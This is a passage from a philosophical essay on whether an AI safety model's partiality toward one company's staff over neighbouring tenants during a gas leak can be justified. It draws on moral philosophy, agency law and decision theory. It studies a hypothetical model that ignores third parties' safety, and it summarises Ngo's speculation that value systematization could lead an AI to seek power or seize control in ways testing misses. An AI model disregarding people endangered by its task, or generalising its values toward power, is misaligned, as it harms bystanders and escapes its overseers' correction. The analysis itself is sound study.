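Few people think that all partiality is a mistake. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, describes a father on a riverbank after two canoes have capsized. He can rescue either his daughter from the far canoe or two children he doesn't know from the near one. Many people would say he may save his daughter, even though one more child dies as a result. If they are right, an agent can examine its partiality and keep it for a good reason, and perhaps A's model could too.

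The good reason for partiality is harder to identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* quotes William Godwin's question, "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'". Simon Keller's book *Partiality* (2013) sorts the answers by whether they locate the reason in the agent's own projects, in the relationship between the two parties, or in the individual the agent cares for.

### Projects, relationships and individuals

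Bernard Williams argued that some commitments, which he called *ground projects*, give a person a reason to go on living at all. They include deep attachments to particular people. If morality required people to drop their ground projects whenever this was necessary for the total good, they would have to give up what makes them care about anything, including morality.

Williams also thought that looking for a justification could itself be a mistake. In his example, a man can save only one of the people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife and because it is permissible to save one's wife in situations like this, he has had what Williams calls "one thought too many". She might have hoped that he would think only of her. Despite this apparent objection, the engineer can keep asking A's model for a principled ground, because an agent can have one without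 thinking of it at the time. The husband can save her without considering any rule and still explain later why another husband could rightly do the same.

A's model may well have a ground project, since protecting the staff could be the only thing it cares about. But Williams's argument is about agents who would have to give up their projects, and the model can warn the tenants without giving up anything. The husband would be like the model if he brought his wife ashore and then sat down next to a lifebelt while a stranger drowned, and "She's my wife" wouldn't explain why he didn't help the stranger. According to the encyclopedia, Williams also conceded that more universal moral demands can challenge ground projects.

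Samuel Scheffler argues that the reason for partiality lies in the relationship. Valuing a relationship for its own sake, he says, partly consists in seeing the other person's needs as special reasons to act. Someone who sees no more reason to help a friend than to help a stranger doesn't value the friendship. So anyone with good reason to value a relationship also has good reason to be partial within it. Scheffler calls such reasons "presumptively decisive", meaning that they normally settle what to do but can be outweighed. Niko Kolodny gives a similar account of love. He thinks that love is a way of valuing a relationship, and that it is appropriate only if the relationship exists and is worth valuing. This explains why it makes sense for a mother to love her daughter, and why the same love would be puzzling in a man who had once seen the girl on a bus.

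A's model has some history with the staff. It may have watched over them for two years and learned who ignores alarms. Even if the staff don't value the model in return, it could still value them, as parents value babies who can't yet value them back.

A bigger problem appears when an accountant leaves A on a Friday. She and the model still have the same history on Saturday, but the model no longer protects her. On Monday it gives full weight to her replacement, whom it has never dealt with. An agent that valued its relationship with the accountant wouldn't behave this way.

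The model could instead have a relationship with A itself, which survives changes of staff. People feel loyal to firms and clubs, but the encyclopedia traces this loyalty to identification with a group, whose fortunes the loyal person comes to share. It contrasts human loyalty with a trained animal's, citing George Fletcher's point that a guard dog distracted by a burglar's steak hasn't betrayed its owner, because it just wasn't trained well enough. If an intruder talked A's model into switching off the alarms, the engineers would probably treat this as a fault in the model and wouldn't feel betrayed, so the model's tie to A may be more like the dog's than an employee's.

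Keller himself thinks that when a friend needs help, the reason to help is the friend, not the friendship. The friendship is closer to an enabling condition, because of which the friend's value gives us more reason to act than it gives a passer-by. This could apply to A's model without any assumptions about its inner life, since A's staff matter whatever the model is like. But the tenants matter for the same reason, so while Keller's account could perhaps justify doing more for the staff, it is hard to see how it could justify doing nothing for the tenants.

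### Love that needs no reason

Harry Frankfurt, in *The Reasons of Love* (2004), thinks it is a mistake to look for a reason behind love. His children are precious to him because he loves them, and he didn't come to love them by noticing that they were more valuable than other children. His love gives him reasons to look after them. He defines love as a disinterested concern for the good of a particular, irreplaceable individual, and he thinks people can't start or stop loving at will. He comments on Williams's drowning case that a loving husband wouldn't need to think anything at all.

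If Frankfurt is right, partiality can be arbitrary in the sense used here without being a defect. A's model could tell the engineer that it loves the staff and has no further reason. It could also go on loving the staff after reflection, like the parents who learn that evolution explains their love.

The model's behaviour towards the accountant suggests that it doesn't love the staff in this sense, though. Nobody can replace a person one loves, but the model transferred its concern to the new accountant over a weekend. Even if it did love the staff, love, like gratitude, would explain what the model does for them but not its indifference to the tenants.

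### Loyalty that comes with a role

A building's safety officer should stop looking after an accountant who leaves on Friday and start looking after her replacement on Monday, though it would be strange for a friend to do the same. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a lawyer can be zealously loyal to a client without any feeling for them. Her loyalty is justified by the purpose of her profession, for instance in a legal system where each side has its own advocate. An AI can have this kind of role without affection or a shared history, so role-based loyalty is the most plausible principled ground for its partiality.

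Outsiders could also accept this reason. Hare argued that if mothers cared equally for all the children in the world, children would be worse provided for, because responsibility spread so thinly would disappear. Similarly, a safety system that knows one floor well, including who uses a wheelchair and who works late, probably protects people better than one that knows a little about every floor in the city. B's staff could agree to that arrangement as readily as A's. One objection in the encyclopedia is that a mother who knows Hare's rationale may feel less bound to her own child. This is less worrying in a safety system, which can do its job well while knowing why it has that job.

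The law of agency details what someone in such a role owes. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that the legal relationship begins when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent then has a *duty of loyalty*, which requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit and put the principal's interests ahead of the agent's own in everything connected with the relationship. If an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 finds them for $9,000, the agent can't bill the principal $10,000 and keep the difference.

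The duty exists partly to cover what the principal didn't think to mention. The law also gives agents *implied authority* to do what they reasonably understand the task to require. An agent told to send a document by overnight mail can choose the courier. If the principal set a $100 limit and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50. If A had never mentioned the neighbours, its model could reasonably have assumed that A would want them warned about a gas leak. But A trained the model to disregard them, so it matters how far a principal's wishes can bind an agent.

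Riedl and Desai write that "the principal's authority never supersedes the law." Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, an agent who wrongfully injures a third party is liable even when following the principal's orders. Agency law also encourages agents to disclose whom they act for, so third parties can decide whether to deal with that principal.

These limits would rule out pumping gas into the fourth floor, but they may not require a warning, because American law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers. But the duty of loyalty gives the model no reason to stay silent. It mainly forbids agents from profiting at the principal's expense, and A loses nothing if the tenants are warned. Even lawyers, whose role is among the most partisan, don't have to put the client first however much others are harmed. The American Bar Association's model rules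 let them reveal a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm.

Suppose the building has one fan, which can clear the gas from only one floor at a time. The model's role justifies clearing the third floor first. It doesn't justify leaving the fan there all evening after the gas has gone, in case someone comes back, and it certainly doesn't justify running the fan in reverse to push the gas upstairs. A's own safety officer would have no right to do that, and A can't give its model a permission that A doesn't have. The encyclopedia quotes the political consultant James Carville's view that "sticking with" one party requires "sticking it to" another, but argues that in most contexts people can favour someone, as loyal parents favour their own children, without treating others badly.

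Riedl and Desai warn against treating software as equivalent to a human agent. Unlike a human agent, software doesn't consent to the relationship and can't be fined or imprisoned for misconduct. So A's model can't owe the staff special care on the grounds that it accepted the job, as a human safety officer could. In his work on patriotism, Keller argues that people often show bad faith about loyalties they didn't choose, because they resist examining them and explain away any challenge. The encyclopedia expresses doubt that this is true of unchosen loyalties in general. But the argument from the division of labour doesn't depend on consent, since even a conscripted lifeguard has good reason to watch his own stretch of beach.

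An AI's role can also leave it unclear whom it should be loyal to. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds the same item for $425 and $450, and buys it at the higher price because the company that deployed the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty to the customer. A model that defends its partiality by citing its role therefore has to know whose agent it is.

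### Parfit's arbitrary lines

The model might offer no ground for caring only about A, whether love, a job, or anything else. Followers of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would say that this concern may be unkind but can't be irrational, unless it involves a false belief or some other error in theoretical reasoning. Parfit (1984) disagrees in *Reasons and Persons* and supports his view with examples of imaginary people.

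A man with *Within-a-Mile Altruism* cares greatly about everyone less than a mile from his home and little about anyone further away. After a flood, he gives generously to victims within the mile but nothing to those a mile and a quarter away. He does this because he cares less about people beyond the mile, not because he has adopted it as a rule to limit his giving.

Another has *Future-Tuesday Indifference*. He cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about those that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

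Parfit calls both patterns irrational because nothing about the suffering itself explains the difference in concern. The suffering differs only in its position, which is an arbitrary basis for caring more or less about it. The fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it, and it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

He doesn't extend this criticism to every odd desire. Nobody is irrational for loving cold showers, and he thinks wanting there to be parsley on the moon, Nagel's example, is an excellent whim. He is also less critical of biases in which concern fades gradually. Many people care less about pain the further off it is, which he thinks may be defensible. It is harder to defend a man who cares equally about all pain in the next twelve months and half as much about any pain after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen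 months from now over two weeks eleven months from now.

It isn't obvious what Parfit would say about A's model. He thinks that people who care more about their own community aren't irrational, and that someone with no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational either. If the model regards A's staff as its community, he might not consider it irrational. If its concern stops at the third-floor ceiling, the model resembles his Within-a-Mile Altruist, whose concern he considers irrational because it stops at an arbitrary distance. The engineer could test which description fits by checking whether the model's concern still covers an employee who is upstairs during a leak.

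A model that goes by employment instead of location can still draw a line that looks arbitrary. Suppose a contractor is working late on the third floor and her contract ends at midnight. At 11.59 the model would do anything to get her out, and at 12.01 it would do nothing, although the gas is just as dangerous to her. One justification might be that the contract marks a relationship that matters. But this again gives a reason for the model's partiality, and that reason would have to explain why the end of the relationship should leave her with no standing at all, rather than the standing of any other person in the building.

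In *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), the philosopher Richard Chappell distinguishes policies from ultimate concerns. People can't help everyone, so they sometimes have to limit whom they help, and a policy of helping only those within a mile can be perfectly rational. But Chappell thinks it is irrational to judge that people farther away really matter less. On this view, a model that warned only the third floor because its transmitter reached no further would be doing nothing wrong if it wished it could reach the fourth.

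Chappell also uses coherence to argue for wider concern. Someone who cares about himself and his friends could make his desires more unified by adding a general desire for human well-being, which would help to explain and justify his existing concerns. Chappell concludes that if rationality favours coherence, even an amoralist has reason to care about others. This resembles the consistency argument, but it doesn't require the amoralist's existing desires to contradict each other.

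A commenter on Chappell's post objected that this process has no natural place to stop. A person who extends concern from himself to all people could extend it to all organisms, then from happiness to every other emotion, and then to every characteristic of every object. The simplest pattern would be to rank every outcome equally, which amounts to caring about nothing. Chappell replied that it isn't objectionably arbitrary to prefer happiness to misery, and that everything depends on which distinctions really matter. That seems reasonable in the case of happiness, but it means the argument needs more than coherence. It also needs a judgment about what is worth caring about, and Hume's followers deny that reason can supply one.

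### Street's coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street takes Hume's side in a 2009 paper called *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She holds a view called *constructivism*, set out in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, that the only facts about what an agent has reason to do are those that follow from the agent's own point of view. An agent can still be wrong about its reasons. If someone judges that she must get to Rome immediately, and only a plane will get her there in time, she has a reason to take a plane even if she hasn't realised this. But if all her judgments are consistent with one another and she has the facts right, she can't be wrong about her reasons. Street calls agents whose values are strange but fully consistent *ideally coherent eccentrics*, and she thinks they make no mistake.

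Critics of Street's view use an example that goes back to a 1999 essay by Gibbard. In it, an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula judges that he has reason to torture people for fun, and none of his other values conflicts with this judgment. If reasons depend only on an agent's own point of view, then he does have a reason to torture people. Street accepts that what matters is contingent in this way, but many philosophers regard the case as good grounds for rejecting constructivism.

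Gibbard can agree that Caligula is coherent and still say that he ought to stop. He thinks that judging what someone ought to do is something like planning what to do in that person's situation, even one the planner will never be in, such as Brutus's on the Ides of March. People can plan not to torture anyone if they were Caligula, and both their plan and Caligula's are coherent. Gibbard says that his account leaves room for any coherent answer to moral questions, so he can't use it alone to show which plan is better. In the same way, A's engineer can judge that the model ought to warn the tenants without finding a flaw in its reasoning.

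Street also tries to make the Tuesday case seem less absurd. Chappell describes her defence in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). If the man minds the pain once Tuesday arrives, he will book the operation on Monday and try to get out of it on Tuesday. To avoid this conflict, Street imagines Indy, who is indifferent to Tuesday pain at all times, including on Tuesdays. Indy meets the pain calmly, like a Buddhist monk who can detach himself from the heat of burning coals. It is doubtful whether he suffers in the ordinary way, so his choice of Tuesday no longer looks obviously irrational.

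Chappell answers that Indy differs from the man Parfit had in mind, because pain feels different to Indy on Tuesdays. If he were in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that he no longer minded pain and work out that it was Tuesday. So he may be choosing the days on which he suffers least, which is an ordinary preference.

To separate the two motives, Chappell gives Indy a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. The machine that causes the Tuesday suffering also makes him believe it is Wednesday, so he can't detach himself from the pain. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

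This is a good objection to Street's example, but it doesn't refute her theory. She could say that Indy chooses Tuesday, that his choice seems crazy to almost everyone, and that he still makes no mistake by his own standards. But she could no longer suggest that such people stop seeming irrational once we imagine them in enough detail.

The engineer could run a similar test on A's model. Perhaps the model has detailed records about the staff, including who has asthma, but only a headcount for the fourth floor. She could give it equally detailed records about the tenants. If it then began to warn them, its partiality had depended on how much it knew about people, not on whom they worked for. If it still didn't warn them, she would have good evidence that it was partial to A as such. Parfit and Street would then disagree about whether it was making a mistake.

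### What the model ought to conclude and what it would conclude

Street thinks rationality constrains only how an agent's attitudes fit together, while Parfit and Chappell think it also constrains what is worth caring about.

If Parfit is right, a model that disregards the tenants because of an arbitrary line is making a mistake, even if all its attitudes fit together. Its care for A alone shouldn't survive reflection. But the model could remove the arbitrary line either by caring about the tenants too or by ceasing to care about A, and Parfit thinks caring about nobody may not be irrational. To rule this out, he would need the stronger claim that rationality requires everyone to care about the needs of others. Parfit says someone who shares his general approach could make this claim, but he leaves open whether they should.

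If Street is right, what the model ought to conclude depends on its other judgments. If it sincerely judges that anyone's suffering is a reason to help, it already has a reason to warn the tenants, just as the traveller to Rome has a reason to take a plane. If it cares only about A and none of its other judgments conflicts with this, it has no reason to change.

The hardest case for Street is a model that judges both that all suffering matters and that only A's staff matter. She thinks the more deeply held judgment determines what the model has reason to do. Someone who wants a bowl of chili but is allergic to the nuts in it has reason not to eat it, because their wish for a long life has much more support from the rest of what they value. It is hard to guess which judgment would have more support in A's model.

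Reflection may also leave two conflicting judgments evenly balanced. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a person who judges both that she ought to have the soup and not the salad, and that she ought to have the salad and not the soup. Neither judgment is deeper than the other. On Street's theory, the conflict means that she hasn't really made either judgment, so she seems to have no reason to choose either dish. The paper calls this highly implausible, since both would make a decent lunch. It would be even less plausible to say that A's model has no reason to act either way during a gas leak because its judgments about the tenants are evenly balanced.

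All of this concerns what the model ought to conclude, whereas what it would conclude is a question about its psychology. Gibbard explains how the two are related. Someone might work out that in ideal conditions, with full information vividly in mind and while alert and dispassionate, they would judge that the father ought to save his daughter. But it doesn't follow that he ought to save her unless judgments made in those conditions deserve trust, and to say that they do is to make a further claim about what one ought to do.

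The engineer could try to create such conditions for A's model by giving it the tenants' names, a full account of what gas does to people, and plenty of time to think. If it still concluded that only the staff matter, she would learn something important about how it will behave. But she would have little reason to treat its conclusion as an insight into ethics, since A's training may have shaped how the model judges as well as what it cared about at the start.

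Conversely, the model might never reach the conclusion it ought to reach. Suppose Parfit is right and the model's attitudes are fully coherent. Then the model can't find its mistake by noticing a conflict among them. It would have to see in some other way that working for A doesn't make a person's suffering count for more, and then be moved by it. Chappell, who believes there are such truths, concedes that nothing guarantees people will recognise good reasons when they come across them.

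The model might also extend its care even if it didn't have to. If Street is right, a coherent model could keep its partiality without error. It might still prefer values that are simpler or easier to explain to the tenants, though this is uncertain. *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* discusses why people who don't believe in mind-independent moral truths should try to systematise their values at all. The usual method treats intuitions about cases as imperfect evidence of true underlying principles, but anti-realists think there are no such principles to find. An anti-realist model could find its care for A untidy and still leave it unchanged.

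Street and Parfit agree that conflict among an agent's own attitudes is a fault. If caring only for its principal inevitably produced such conflicts, the model would have a reason to change on either view, so it matters whether an agent that cares for only one party can be coherent.

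## What formal coherence requires of a partial agent

An agent that cares about only one party can be coherent, as long as it is consistent about who belongs to that party. *Coherence* only rules out preferences that would make an agent lose by its own standards. An agent loses when it ends up with an outcome that is worse in some way it cares about, and better in none, than another it could have had. A model that lets the fourth floor fill with gas hasn't lost anything in this sense if it doesn't care about the fourth floor.

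### The axioms and the money pump

Decision theorists usually define coherence in terms of *expected utility*. To calculate an option's expected utility, one gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the pattern of maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms about lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with given probabilities.

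- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and likewise for any other odds.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it would swap Y for a gamble between X and Z when X is likely enough, and keep Y when X is unlikely enough.

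The usual argument that agents should obey these axioms is the *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of a job candidate in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is so much better. But she prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post, since each step up in rank costs only a little pay. The dean lets her switch from the full professorship to the assistant post, then to the associate post, and then back to the full professorship, charging her $20 each time. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and with the same preferences she would pay to make the same trades again.

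If she knew what was coming, she could avoid this by keeping the assistant post, because she would see that taking the associate post would lead her to buy back the full professorship. But the dean can change the order. He first asks for $20 to leave her offer alone. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post, and if she turns that down, the assistant post. She knows that she would accept the assistant post, so she would take the associate post to avoid that. Refusing to pay would therefore make her an associate professor, and she would rather pay the $20 and stay a full professor.

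The number of such deans doesn't matter to Gustafsson's argument, because he thinks someone's rationality can't depend on being lucky enough never to meet one.

### Why any weights are coherent

Suppose A's model ranks lotteries by the expected value of

*U* = *w*(A) × (welfare of A's staff) + *w*(B) × (welfare of B's staff).

Each lottery then has a single number. The model's preferences are complete because any two numbers can be compared, and transitive because "at least as large as" is transitive. Independence holds because if X has a higher number than Y, mixing the same chance of Z into both shrinks the difference but can't reverse it. Continuity holds because as X becomes more likely in a gamble between X and Z, the gamble's number moves smoothly from Z's to X's, passing the number of any Y ranked between them. All of this is true whatever the weights are.

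Suppose a fan can either stay on the third floor or divide its time between floors. Staying is worth 10 units to A's staff and nothing to B's staff, while dividing its time is worth 9 to A's staff and 10 to B's. If *w*(A) is 1 and *w*(B) is 0, the model keeps the fan on the third floor, because 10 is more than 9. If both weights are 1, it divides the fan's time, because 19 is more than 10. If *w*(A) is 1 and *w*(B) is −1, the model counts harm to B's staff as a gain and keeps the fan on the third floor. All three models satisfy the axioms. So does a model with both weights at 0, which cares about nobody. It is indifferent between all lotteries, so nobody can take anything from it that it cares about.

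Coherence alone therefore gives a model no reason to be impartial. Even Parfit's man who cares little about anyone more than a mile away could satisfy the axioms by giving one weight to people within a mile and a lower weight to everyone else.

One of the milder forms of partiality violates the axioms. Suppose the model always puts A's staff first but uses the tenants' welfare to break ties. It would warn the tenants whenever doing so didn't harm the staff, which is better than A's model does now. But it would also prefer any chance of sparing an employee a headache, however small, to the certainty of saving a tenant's life. This violates continuity. Gustafsson has only a near money pump against such preferences, in which the agent pays a fixed price for an arbitrarily small chance of a benefit. Here the tenants would bear the loss. The model could satisfy continuity by giving the tenants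 a small positive weight or no weight at all, and the axioms give no reason to choose the kinder option.

### A contractor on the boundary

A partial agent becomes incoherent if whom it cares about depends on how a case is described. Suppose training left A's model with two definitions of who belongs to A: people under contract to A, and citizens of the country where A is based. Both definitions give the same answer for almost everyone on the third floor, but they give different answers for C, a contractor from abroad. The model counts her when she is described as a contractor and disregards her when she is described as a foreign national.

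The model controls a desk fan with three settings. P blows fresh air at C, who sits closest to the leak. Q blows it at an employee, E, at high speed, and R blows it at E at low speed.

| Setting | Benefit | Value if C counts | Value if C doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 units to C | 2 | 0 |
| Q | 1 unit to E | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0.5 units to E | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the choice is between P and Q, the request describes C as a contractor, and the model prefers P. It prefers Q to R however C is described. When the choice is between R and P, the request describes her as a foreign national, and the model prefers R. The model therefore prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, so its preferences form a cycle, as the job candidate's did.

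Suppose the fan starts on P, and each change of setting drains the battery in E's gas alarm, leaving him 0.1 units worse off. Someone suggests R. The model leaves C out, compares 0.4 with 0, and switches. Someone suggests Q, and the model compares 0.8 with 0.4 and switches again. Then someone suggests P. This time the model counts C, compares 1.7 with 0.8, and switches back to P. E has now lost 0.3 units. By the model's own standards, this is worse than the start whether or not C counts, because C is no better off and E is worse off.

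This could happen without anyone exploiting the model, since three ordinary requests in an unlucky order would be enough. Wording can affect what a deployed model does, as it did when Grok 4 searched for Musk's views.

The model can remove the cycle by always counting C, which gives the order P, Q, R, or by never counting her, which gives Q, R, P. Each solution reverses one of the three original preferences, so neither is a smaller change. The model could also give C an intermediate weight. If she always counts for 0.3 of an employee, P is worth 0.6 and the order is Q, P, R, but this reverses two of the original preferences.

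Coherence requires a fixed boundary but doesn't limit how wide or narrow it is. The boundary could include everyone who can suffer, or only 41 people on a list that nobody can explain. It could also be a rule whose results change with the facts, such as one that protects only people under contract. That rule may be arbitrary, but it doesn't create a preference cycle when a contract ends.

The model's preferences would not be cyclic if helping a contractor and helping a foreign national counted as different outcomes, because it could then consistently rank the first above Q and the second below R. Gustafsson replies to this kind of defence that if agents could divide outcomes as finely as they liked, no sequence of choices would ever be irrational. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. C breathes the same air whichever label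 a request uses for her, so the defence needs a reason why the label matters.

This principle goes beyond formal consistency, as Gustafsson acknowledges. Someone could use it to argue for impartiality by adding that it is irrational to care whether a suffering person works for A. Relieving an employee and relieving a tenant would then count as the same outcome, so a model that preferred one to the other would be incoherent. But that added claim would already rule out partiality without any appeal to coherence.

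### Whether capable agents have to be coherent

Whether a capable AI would get rid of such conflicts is a separate question. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that self-improving AI systems would be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. If he is right, A's model would notice the losses its confusion about C was causing and settle on a boundary. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of this forecast, accepts that an agent without a utility function is exploitable, but objects that this doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to acquire one, since real agents can only approximate rationality.

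*There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT), raises a more basic objection. People in AI safety had often claimed that, according to certain theorems, an agent must either act as if it maximises expected utility or be liable to lose by its own standards. The paper argues that no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects expected utility to the four axioms, but doesn't show that agents who violate them lose anything. Dutch book arguments, which show how to win money for certain from someone whose probabilities are inconsistent, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that do worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. That leaves money pumps, which depend on debatable assumptions about how agents choose.

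EJT thinks the argument fails at completeness. An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent, or it may have a *preferential gap*, and adding a small bonus to one option can show which. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. A gap like this violates completeness, so the person can't be maximising expected utility.

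Suppose A's model has a gap between helping the staff and helping the tenants. The fan is on the third floor, and someone suggests moving it to the fourth. The model has no preference, so it might agree. Someone then suggests moving the fan back but running it at a slightly lower speed. The model might agree again, because such a small difference doesn't settle which floor to help. The fan would then be back on the third floor at a lower speed, which is worse than what the model started with. But its preferences never forced it to accept either suggestion. EJT points out that it can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If the model knows what offers are coming and can plan ahead, this policy never requires it to act against its preferences.

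Gustafsson thinks rational agents wouldn't follow such a policy. In his view, once the fan's original setting is no longer available, an agent should ignore having given it up and consider only the remaining options. Using this assumption and a few others, he constructs a money pump that forces agents with gaps to pay. EJT replies that Gustafsson is trying to show what rationality requires, whereas the forecast is about what capable AIs will do, and they have good reason to adopt a policy that protects them. EJT's argument seems better for predicting how A's model will behave, since following the policy only requires the model to remember what it turned down.

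This doesn't help a model with the cycle over C. Gustafsson's money pump against cyclic preferences doesn't assume that preferences are complete, and EJT's policy works only for agents whose strict preferences are transitive. To avoid returning to P at a loss, the model would have to keep Q even though it prefers P.

Some readers thought EJT's title overstated the case, because the theorems exist and bear on coherence. One asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Another suggested a system that learns to imitate human values, since those values may well be incomplete. A's model could be such a system if its trainers never decided how to weigh the staff against the tenants.

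A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, turned the missing theorem into a precise conjecture and found a counterexample in a game where a player can either decline to play and get nothing, or name a whole number. She loses if her number matches a hidden one and wins otherwise. No other strategy is sure to do at least as well as declining, since any number might be the hidden one. But there are infinitely many numbers, so whatever probabilities she assigns and however much she dislikes losing, some number is unlikely enough to be the hidden one that it is worth naming. Declining therefore never maximises her expected utility. One commenter felt that a player who turns down every good bet just because she could lose is still doing something wrong. The post leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum length.

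Practical considerations also weaken Omohundro's forecast. A cycle hurts the model only if requests come in the wrong order, or if someone who knows about the cycle controls the offers. A person who wants to exploit the model can usually lie to it instead, and a utility function doesn't protect against that. Searching for every conflict also takes computing power that the model could use to detect leaks. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have cyclic preferences, and many companies do well anyway. So a capable model will probably remove the conflicts that regularly cause it losses, and may never remove the rest. If questions about C come up every day, the model has a reason to settle her status, but not a reason to include her rather than exclude her.

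### An agent that can't rank its principal and an outsider

Having no settled preference between the staff and the tenants is different from giving the tenants no weight. A model that cares about both groups but can't compare them will still send the tenants a warning that doesn't harm the staff, because this is better for one group and no worse for the other. A model whose *w*(B) is 0 has no reason to send it. The inability to compare the groups matters only when they compete for something, such as the fan.

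In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth argued that an agent with incomplete preferences needn't be exploitable, and that one can think of it as a committee whose members each have a veto. He changed his mind four years later. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell, argues that such a committee has an incentive to settle its differences in advance.

In their example, two people share a pizza. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They get random offers to swap their pizza for another, and either can veto a swap. If they have mushroom, John vetoes anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes pepperoni. Since both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, they agree that John will sometimes allow a swap to anchovy and David will sometimes allow a swap to pepperoni, with the odds chosen so that they end up with anchovy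 as often as before. The only effect is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits them both.

If A's model had one part that favoured the staff and another that favoured the tenants, the two parts could make a similar deal, which would in effect set *w*(A) and *w*(B). But the terms would depend on which choices tended to come up and how well each part bargained, so the tenants might do badly even if they mattered just as much as the staff.

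The model might not need a deal. Wentworth and Lorell's argument, which they present as a sketch, assumes that both parties expect the same offers, and that they think ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade. It also depends on the vetoes. EJT agrees that an agent that accepts only clear improvements can miss gains, but his own policy avoids this without a deal.

Even under that policy, the model might not stay undecided. A commenter observed that an agent that acts consistently with its past choices will look more and more as if it had complete preferences. EJT accepts that a wide enough variety of past decisions would have this effect, though it could take a very long time or never happen. If it happened to A's model, early choices that were close to random could gradually determine how much the tenants count. Two copies in identical buildings might end up treating their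 tenants quite differently because they happened to point the fan in different directions during their first few leaks.

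## How a capable model might simplify its own values

A's model can be coherent wherever it draws the boundary of its concern, as long as it keeps that boundary fixed. But some boundaries are simpler to state than others. If "everyone who can suffer" is simpler than "everyone who can suffer and works for A", a pressure toward simple values might lead the model to care about the tenants too, even though coherence alone doesn't.

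The AI researcher Richard Ngo described such a pressure in a 2023 post called *Value systematization*, his term for coming to treat many values as cases of a simpler, broader one.

### From narrow values to a broad one

Suppose training left A's model with a few narrow values: sounding the alarm when there is gas, letting the night shift sleep, and keeping staff records private. One night the sensors pick up a trace of gas near a sleeping employee, and the first two values conflict. On another night a pipe bursts, and none of the values applies. The model then finds a broader value that covers both cases, such as keeping A's staff from harm. The old values become special cases of it. Sleep matters because tired people have accidents, and privacy matters because leaked records hurt people.

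This can change behaviour a good deal, because a special case now counts only as far as the broader value supports it. Ngo gives the example of someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty is merely useful, and starts lying whenever that works better. A's model might similarly start opening private records whenever it predicts that this would keep someone safe.

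Ngo compares simplifying values to science, where relativity turned Newton's mechanics into a special case. Just as scientists trade simplicity against fit with the data, an agent choosing values trades simplicity against *conservatism*, his term for preserving the values and goals it already has. He thinks utilitarians care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. He thinks it is easier to reconcile conservatism with widening one's concern from oneself and one's neighbours to a much larger moral circle.

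Ngo has several reasons to expect capable AI systems to simplify their values. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency with techniques such as weight decay, which pushes a network's internal numbers toward zero. In *grokking*, a network that seems to have stopped learning suddenly gets much better at new examples after further training, probably because it has found a simpler solution. If developers reward a model for describing its intentions accurately before it acts, it may come to favour intentions that are quick to explain. Ngo also expects a highly capable system to notice where its values give no clear answer, and to repair them.

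But Ngo warns against relying too much on the human case. People systematize their moral views more than almost anything else. Hardly anyone tries to unify their taste in food, for example. Training changes a network in small steps, which tends to preserve what is already there. Artificial networks can also be much larger than brains and learn from more data, so they may need simple values less than people do. Ngo admits that the whole idea is speculative.

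Systematization could make a model's goals better or worse. In Ngo's examples, a system that values human morality and cooperation with other AIs might come to value benevolence toward agents in general, while one that values curiosity, new tools and spare resources might come to value power over the world. He considers systematization the most plausible way for an AI to acquire goals that would lead it to seize control. It would also be hard to catch in testing, because an unfamiliar situation might trigger it. Ngo compares this to a politician who sincerely promises to govern well but only thinks hard about what to do with power after winning.

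### Three readings of one training record

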